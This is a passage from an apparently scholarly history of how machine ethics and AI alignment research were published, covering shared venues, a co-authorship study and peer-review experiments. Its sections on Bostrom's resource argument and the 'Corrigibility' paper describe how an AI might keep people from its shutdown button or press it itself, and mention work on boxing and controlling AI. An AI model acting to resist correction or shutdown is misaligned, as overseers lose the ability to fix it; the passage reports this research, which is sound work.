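If separate venues kept the two literatures apart, the gap should have narrowed where both groups published in the same place. They shared the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, a series of AAAI workshops that began in 2015, and a conference on AI, ethics and society that began in 2018. Sharing the journal had little visible effect on citations, but the workshops led at least one group of machine ethicists to join an argument about alignment.

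### *Minds and Machines* in 2012

Machine ethicists had published in *Minds and Machines* since 2004, and alignment researchers followed in 2012. The online index dblp lists 17 articles in that year's Volume 22, besides an introduction and some book reviews. Two are about alignment, Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" and an article he wrote with two FHI colleagues. Judging by their titles, none of the other fifteen is about machine ethics, so the two groups shared the journal's readers but did not appear together that year.

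In "The Superintelligent Will", Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He also makes the argument about resources that Soares and Fallenstein later used. Even a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might never have enough resources. After making the paperclips, it could use more resources to count them again and again, because each count would make success slightly more certain and nothing in its goal would weigh against counting again.

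The Andersons had answered in 2007 that designers could leave out human selfishness. That would not stop such a machine, but Bostrom did not cite them. His 22 references include two works by Yudkowsky, an unpublished SIAI paper by Shulman and two books by the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, and none is about giving machines ethical principles. He thanks three anonymous referees, so either they did not ask for such references or he did not add them. He also thanks Muehlhauser, who had read widely in machine ethics, so at least one of the article's readers knew what it left out.

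The article came out in a special issue, which Müller (2012) describes in *Introduction* as invited papers from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, held in Thessaloniki in October 2011. He calls the idea of machines surpassing human intelligence "now acceptable" and notes that it is central both to Bostrom's paper and to one by Hubert Dreyfus, a veteran critic of AI. According to the conference website, PT-AI, the authors had to pass two stages of review.

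Those papers also had a sympathetic editor in Vincent Müller, who organised the conference and edited the issue. He taught in Thessaloniki and held a fellowship at Oxford. *Report for "The Reasoner"* (Müller 2011) lists AAAI and Oxford-FutureTech, a programme that Bostrom directed, among the conference's sponsors. Yampolskiy gave his talk against machine ethics at the same conference, but it was published in the companion book, where readers of the journal would not have come across it.

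The other alignment article appeared in an ordinary issue in November, so it had no such help. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) discusses how to control an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. It cites several of Yudkowsky's web pages, including an entry in the LessWrong wiki, and acknowledges help from Yudkowsky, Shulman, Salamon and Hanson. The journal was evidently willing to print an argument that drew on SIAI's informal writing, though it is unknown whether it would have done so for authors without Oxford addresses.

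### The AAAI workshops

In January 2015 AAAI held a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, where both groups presented work. Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI presented "Corrigibility", written with Stuart Armstrong of FHI. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson presented their latest method for making robots behave ethically. Kaj Sotala spoke about how a machine might learn human concepts. The workshop also accepted a paper by Hibbard, ten years after the organisers of the machine ethics symposium had turned him down.

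"Corrigibility" is about machines that let people correct them. Suppose a machine earns a normal score for doing its job, and a different score for shutting down once someone presses a button. If shutting down is worth less, the machine has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth more, it has a reason to press the button itself. Armstrong's remedy was to adjust the second score so that the machine expects the same either way:

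reward after a press = shutdown score + (expected normal score without a press − expected shutdown score after a press)

A machine with this reward gains nothing by guarding the button or pressing it. But it has no reason to keep the button working, or to put one in any new machine it builds. Soares and his co-authors concluded that no known proposal met all their requirements.

The Andersons' robot, also designed for eldercare, would rank its possible actions by a principle that a program had learned from particular cases. Ethicists first had to agree on the right action in each case. The Andersons expected them to do so fairly often, because people agree more easily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other.

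These papers deal with two parts of one problem. The Andersons tried to get the principle right before anyone used the robot. "Corrigibility," the MIRI paper, assumes that designers will get something wrong and examines whether the machine will let them fix it. A robot that had learned a bad principle from its cases would need that kind of correction. But "Corrigibility" builds on work by Omohundro, Bostrom and Armstrong and does not use the Andersons' method. The two groups shared a room for two days but did not combine their work as a result.

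Some of the workshops' papers could be counted in both fields. The Zurich survey of machine ethics included Armstrong's 2015 paper and the one that David Abel and colleagues presented at the next workshop, in 2016.

"Value Alignment or Misalignment" (2017), by the machine ethics group of Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz, responded to Stuart Russell's alignment proposal that a machine could learn human values by inverse reinforcement learning. In this method, the machine watches how people behave and infers what they are trying to achieve. The group objected that behaviour is a poor guide to norms, because a norm can concern something a person should have done but did not, or a situation that has never come up. They preferred a hybrid design in which the machine also represents some norms explicitly. Their paper took up a problem from alignment research and used that field's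 vocabulary in its title.

This is the clearest case before 2020 of machine ethicists discussing alignment on its own terms at a shared meeting. It supports the idea that separate venues helped keep the two literatures apart. But by 2017 *Superintelligence* had also made the subject famous, and Russell, a leading AI researcher, had taken it up, so Scheutz's group might have answered him wherever they were publishing.

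### The conference on AI, ethics and society

AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery started the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in New Orleans in February 2018. Unlike the workshops, it offered the kind of refereed publication that counts in computer science. Huw Price, who had helped found CSER, was one of the first programme chairs.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz continued their argument at the first conference with an experiment comparing inverse reinforcement learning with their own method of inferring norms. The second conference, in 2019, included work from both communities. There, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues used formal logic to describe a machine that acquires virtues by imitating people it admires. Bringsjord had also attended the 2005 symposium.

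Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared a robot's reward function to a contract. An employer cannot write a contract that covers every situation, and relies on law and custom to fill the gaps. A robot's designers cannot foresee every situation either, but the robot has no law or custom to fall back on. These alignment researchers turned to economics and law for help, although machine ethicists at the same conference were working on how to give a machine norms, which was much closer to what the robot lacked.

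### Co-authorship from 2020 to 2025

The largest study of who works with whom is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller released in December 2025. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve venues between 2020 and 2025. The venues included the main machine learning and computational linguistics conferences, AIES, and two other specialised meetings, one on fairness and accountability (FAccT) and one on secure machine learning.

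Roytburg and Miller first searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. On 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false alarm rates were 41% and 56%. They therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the title and abstract of every match and reject papers mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

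Roytburg and Miller labeled a paper as safety if it had only safety keywords, ethics if it had only ethics keywords, and mixed if it had both. They labeled authors the same way, using the keywords in all of each author's papers. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed. For the main analysis, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together.

They found that 83.1% of collaborations joined people from the same group, a measure called homophily. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. They also examined the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups. They reported in the abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of these links, and repeated the claim in the version published in July 2026. But the results behind the claim rank authors, not papers, and the most connected 5% of authors accounted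 for 88.1% of the links.

Roytburg and Miller used two null models, randomised versions of the network, to test whether such figures could arise by chance. The first kept every collaboration but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The second kept each author's number of collaborators but changed who those collaborators were. They ran each model 1,000 times.

| Share of safety–ethics links carried by | Real network | Labels shuffled | Collaborators changed |
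|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The headline result is much less striking next to the middle column, which shows that the top 5% of authors still carry 86.4% of the links when the labels are handed out at random. The difference of 1.7 points is statistically significant but small. A few prolific people lie on most of the short paths between any two groups of authors in this network, so we can learn little about safety and ethics in particular from their importance.

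Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors to test how fragile the links between the groups were. They report that these links declined much faster than in the null models, but their figures for the top 5% do not support this. After they removed 200 authors, the top 5%'s share had fallen by 37 points in the real network, 39 in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with changed collaborators.

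The 83.1% is hard to interpret because Roytburg and Miller seem to have put each mixed author on the side he or she leaned towards, although they describe these people as "exclusively focused" on one field. A pure safety author has no paper with an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has no paper with a safety keyword, so the two cannot have written a paper together. Yet about 17% of the collaborations in the calculation cross between the groups. The three published percentages also fit together exactly if everyone belongs to one of two groups, with no mixed category. This matters a good deal because, by the study's own labels, 51% of the regular authors in the network had worked on both subjects.

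The labels and the collaborations also come from the same papers. Two co-authors both get their paper's keywords, which pushes them towards the same label, especially if each has only one other paper. Shuffling the labels removes this effect along with any real preference for one's own group, so comparison with the null model can't show how much of the homophily comes from each. Two groups of similar size that mixed at random would show homophily of about 50%. The true figure is probably well above that, but 83.1% is likely too high.

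The distances between authors suggest a weaker division. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were connected, so two ethics researchers were on average slightly further from each other than from a safety researcher. Within seven links, the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

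The study is at best indirect evidence about machine ethics. "Machine ethics" is one of the 102 ethics keywords, which also include hate speech, facial recognition, predictive policing and copyright. FAccT supplied 814 of the papers and AIES 535. Most of the ethics group evidently worked on fairness, accountability and similar subjects, and many of them may never have read the Andersons. Roytburg and Miller left out journals, where much of machine ethics appeared, and preprints, where much of alignment did. They also point out that people can read each other's work without writing papers together.

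The study suggests that people can publish at the same conferences for six years and still mostly work with their own side. It doesn't report homophily separately for each conference, so it cannot show whether researchers mixed more at AIES than at FAccT, which would be a better test of what a shared venue does. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint tracks and review panels drawn from both fields. They observe that even the conference that published their paper tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks when it invites submissions, although the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI set it up to cover both.

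### A journal for alignment

By 2026 alignment researchers could publish at all the main machine learning conferences, but some still thought their more theoretical work had no suitable venue. In *An Alignment Journal*, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel said they wanted papers that deserved closer checking than a blog post gets but did not suit a machine learning conference, for instance because they did not improve a score on a well-known benchmark. Soares had made much the same complaint in 2018.

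The founders assessed the existing venues in a later post for the Alignment Journal. They thought traditional journals were slow, expensive and conservative, and often lacked knowledge of the alignment literature or the problems behind it. They considered machine learning conferences faster, but thought they overvalued short-term capability gains, had rushed and poorly motivated reviewers, and often did not support work outside conventional computer science. In their view, workshops sometimes had good alignment research but filtered it badly and did not provide the formal publications that help authors' careers. The founders were arguing for a new journal, so they had a reason to stress these faults. Their complaint about traditional journals still fits the training explanation quite well, since a referee who does not know a literature cannot easily tell whether a paper adds to it.

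The journal's founders plan to pay reviewers. One tentative scale offers $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with $100 more for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. One reviewer of each accepted paper also writes a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and likely readers, for another $300. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500. The journal keeps reviewers anonymous until it accepts a paper, then publishes their names unless they object. The founders tried out the summaries at a conference in 2025, and authors and reviewers argued over the wording much less often than they had expected, hardly ever in fact.

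MacKinlay and Riedel hope that getting from submission to publication will eventually take about a month. "Cheating Death in Damascus" was published 38 months after it was announced.

A machine ethicist could publish some kinds of work in the Alignment Journal. The journal lists moral philosophy and metaethics in its scope. One of its senior editors, Seth Lazar, is a philosopher, and one of its advisers, Vincent Conitzer, co-wrote the book *Moral AI*. But the editors are unlikely for now to review papers on the "societal impacts, ethics, and governance of AI". They also want each paper to make claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared, and to be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read. A general argument about how a machine should act when moral theories disagree might be accepted, but a program for one eldercare robot probably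 would not.

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could now submit a paper. The journal's website listed four papers under review that day, two of them still without a reviewer and none about machine ethics. They were about letting possibly misaligned AI agents approve each other's actions, what happens when a machine's values are slightly wrong, whether capable agents must contain a model of the world, and the limits of known methods for controlling superintelligence.

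## Experiments on peer review and academic status

Researchers have tested whether well-known authors get better reviews, how often two committees agree about the same paper, and how experts score unfamiliar ideas. Nobody has run an experiment on how referees treated machine ethicists and alignment researchers, but these results help us judge how much we can infer from a single rejection such as Hibbard's.

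### Well-known and unknown authors

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested how seeing authors' names affected reviews at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided the programme committee into reviewers who could see authors' names and employers and reviewers who could not. Almost every one of the 500 papers had two reviewers from each group.

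Tomkins and colleagues measured each paper's quality by its scores from reviewers who couldn't see the authors' names. Among papers of equal measured quality, the odds of a favourable review from someone who saw the names were 1.63 times as high for a paper with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for one from a top-50 university, and 2.10 times as high for one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. A paper that otherwise had a 25% chance of a favourable review would have about a 35% chance with a famous author and about a 41% chance if it came from one of the four companies.

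These estimates may be too high. When two reviewers scored the same paper without seeing names, their scores agreed only modestly (a correlation of 0.38), so those scores were a rough measure of quality. If famous authors wrote better papers in ways the scores missed, some of that quality would look like favouritism. *The role of author identities in peer review*, a 2023 study, cites published concerns about the experiment's design and methods. Tomkins and colleagues ended the experiment before reviewers discussed the papers, so they could not measure any effect on acceptances.

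"Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review" counted authors as famous if they had at least three earlier papers at the same conference and at least a hundred papers overall. Bostrom would not have qualified, though he was well known in philosophy. Machine ethics and alignment each had prominent researchers whom referees from the other field might not have recognised.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, made a cleaner comparison by giving every reviewer the same manuscript. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, a research associate with 42 citations. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review it and received 534 reports. The reviewers knew their reports would be part of a study of peer review, but not how the experiment was designed. The table covers the reviewers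 whose invitation named no author.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |

This is a very large effect, but it comes from one paper, and few authors have a Nobel prize. The penalty for Inoua also shrank when the invitation to review named him. The reviewers who accepted that invitation were milder, and their recommendations no longer differed significantly from those on the anonymous version, though Smith's advantage remained.

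Smith and Inoua worked at the same university, so the experiment measures the effect of fame, not of lacking a university post. Its results therefore apply better to a junior philosopher competing with Bostrom than to Yudkowsky, who had no degree and worked for an institute that most referees had never heard of.

### Smaller effects and contrary results

In an earlier experiment at the *American Economic Review*, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to review with or without the authors' names. Tomkins and colleagues report that showing the names made no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom institutions, but that authors from outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were. The status explanation predicts that SIAI's authors would do worse in that case, though many of Blank's non-academics probably worked for government agencies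 or central banks, which economists respect.

*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review ...* reports a survey experiment in which 4,147 scientists in six disciplines rated abstracts. Changing the authors' country or institution made little clear difference to the ratings. However, an abstract takes much less time to judge than a paper, and a rating in a survey has no consequences.

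Such disagreements are common. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, a 2022 study of computer systems conferences, notes that controlled experiments are few, often cover a single journal or conference, and can lead to incompatible conclusions. *The present and future of peer review*, a 2025 review, calls the biases highly sensitive to context.

Studies without random assignment cover many more papers. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of its articles when reviewers could see authors' names. Alignment researchers were newcomers almost everywhere, but so were machine ethicists who submitted to AI conferences.

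ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, hides authors' names during review, but a preprint can reveal them. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) studied papers close to the conference's acceptance threshold. Among papers with equal scores, ICLR accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. The gap was 3.4 points when a preprint had made the authors identifiable and 0.2 points otherwise. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the less prestigious authors' papers later did better, as they should have if ICLR had held them to a higher standard.

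Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, found a similar pattern in more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. Ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions, and rose more steeply if the authors had posted a preprint before review began. Between the lowest and highest prestige, the extra advantage associated with preprints was only 0.06 to 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and it mattered mostly for borderline papers.

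Alignment researchers often put their work online first, so hiding their names from reviewers would have protected them less than it would have protected most authors. Schwarz, for instance, knew who had written the decision theory paper he refereed. But effects as small as those found at ICLR could not have kept a whole literature out of journals.

### One paper, two committees

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, measured how much the decision on a paper depends on who reviews it. Each time, they chose about a tenth of the submissions at random and gave each one to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports on the 2014 experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on the larger 2021 experiment.

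| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Chance that a second committee would reject an accepted paper | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Chance that a second committee would accept a rejected paper | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2021 a committee accepted 22.7% of these papers on average. A second committee accepted 14.9% of the papers that the first had rejected and 49.4% of those it had accepted. A single rejection is weak evidence about a paper's quality, mainly because most papers get rejected. It is even weaker evidence of prejudice, since the committees disagreed this often without seeing authors' names.

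Luck could also explain why one philosophy journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory while another accepted Levinstein and Soares's paper on the same theory. In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same set of submissions. Of the 302 papers that at least one committee accepted, the other rejected 203, so even the same paper, submitted twice, would often have had different results.

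Chance also affects how to interpret a study by the psychologists Peters and Ceci, which Tomkins and colleagues describe. Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, using false names and invented affiliations such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Editors or reviewers recognised three of the papers, and the journals rejected eight of the nine that went through full review.

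An unknown research centre resembles SIAI more than anything in the later experiments does. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the real names for comparison, so we don't know how often the journals would have rejected them anyway. If each paper had an even chance of rejection the second time, as at NeurIPS, the journals would reject eight or more of the nine only about 2% of the time. If the chance was 80%, as it might be at a very selective journal, they would do so about 44% of the time. The result is suggestive, but its strength depends on this unmeasured rejection rate.

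Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. They divided each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

Once they had removed leniency, the other two parts contributed about equally to the variation in scores. In 2021 the organisers asked senior committee members about papers the committees had disagreed on. In 48% of the answers, the members said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In other cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as a wrong proof or close earlier work.

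Reviewers of the same paper also tend to object to different things. According to *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), only about 34% of reviewers' points in the 2021 experiment matched a point from the other committee. Hibbard's surviving review is therefore a poor guide to what another machine ethicist would have criticised, and Schwarz's report is a poor guide to what another philosopher would have criticised.

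There have been no more experiments of this kind since 2021. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used the public scores of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 to simulate second committees, and estimated that they would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers. Huang found no robust sign that decisions had become more or less consistent.

These percentages do not apply directly to philosophy journals or small symposia. Leading philosophy journals accept a smaller share of papers than NeurIPS, and greater selectivity seems to make decisions more arbitrary. If NeurIPS 2021 had accepted only the papers it chose for talks or special mention, a second committee would have rejected 88.8% of them. Journals also let authors revise, which may help good papers get accepted.

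The machine ethics symposium's organisers may have had a consistent preference. But if they rejected half of all submissions, there was a one in four chance that they would reject both Hibbard's paper and the other one he knew of, even without such a preference.

A rejection also matters less to an author who submits the paper elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found that other venues had published at least 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the papers NeurIPS accepted.

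### Unfamiliar ideas

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found that referees were harder on work from their own field than on work from outside it, the opposite of what the training explanation suggests. In an experiment at an American medical school, they collected 150 short research proposals on hormone-related disease and had 142 medical researchers each score 15 randomly chosen proposals without knowing who had written them.

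Boudreau and colleagues measured how far a proposal was from an evaluator's own work by comparing the proposal's standard medical keywords with those of the evaluator's publications. The most distant evaluators gave scores about one point higher, on a ten-point scale, than the closest ones. Boudreau and colleagues think the closest evaluators were harsher because they noticed more faults.

If this finding held more widely, a machine ethicist would judge an alignment paper more severely than a physicist would. The machine ethics symposium rejected Hibbard's paper and a physics journal accepted Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, which fits that pattern. But the two papers differed in many other ways, and Boudreau and colleagues warn that their evaluators were all medical researchers, who were only about as far apart in expertise as people in different subfields. A philosopher's expertise could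 be much further from the subject of a programmer's essay on superintelligence.

The evaluators scored a proposal's likely impact on patients, disease care or research, whereas a journal referee may also ask whether an author knows the journal's literature. Boudreau and colleagues contrast their result with Li's study of US National Institutes of Health grants, in which Li found that proposals citing committee members were more likely to win. Those committees knew who the applicants were, so personal connections may have mattered too. Still, early alignment papers cited very few machine ethicists, which could have counted against the papers in review.

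High novelty was more clearly linked to lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues counted a proposal as novel if it combined keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Slightly novel proposals scored higher, but the most novel fifth did worse. The estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores. Researchers also cannot assign novelty at random, so the most novel proposals may have scored lower because they were less promising.

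*Is novel research worth doing?*, a 2022 study of peer review at 49 journals, found instead that reviewers' recommendations had no strong connection with novelty. At physics journals, reviewers somewhat favoured papers that combined new elements with familiar ones. Muehlhauser had recommended a similar combination when he told authors to put Friendly AI into philosophers' vocabulary. Early alignment essays were novel in both content and style, and neither study distinguishes between these two kinds of novelty.

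### Papers that authors never submitted

These researchers all studied submitted work, but most early alignment papers were never sent to a journal. For several years, SIAI chose not to prioritize journal articles. Even if journals treated the papers they received fairly, other authors might still have had reason not to submit theirs.

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment offers some indirect evidence of how authors react when they expect rejection. The organisers had asked authors to answer both committees, but in 50 cases they commented only on the copy with the higher scores. Authors outside the experiment were 45% more likely to withdraw their papers after seeing the first reviews, probably because they had only one committee to convince. Authors evidently put less effort into a submission once it looked likely to be rejected, and some people presumably make the same calculation before they submit.

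People who do submit papers usually overestimate their chances. In a 2021 survey of NeurIPS authors, the median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, but the actual rate was about 26%. SIAI's staff would have been more pessimistic if they believed Muehlhauser's 2011 argument that reviewers were biased and journals disfavored novel work.

A real but moderate bias might not have justified that pessimism. Suppose a famous author has a 35% chance of acceptance at each journal and an unknown author has 25%, a gap like the one Tomkins and colleagues estimated for favourable reviews. On average, the famous author would need about three submissions and the unknown author four. The extra submission adds months of waiting, but it takes much less work than writing the paper, and SIAI had almost nobody who could write one.
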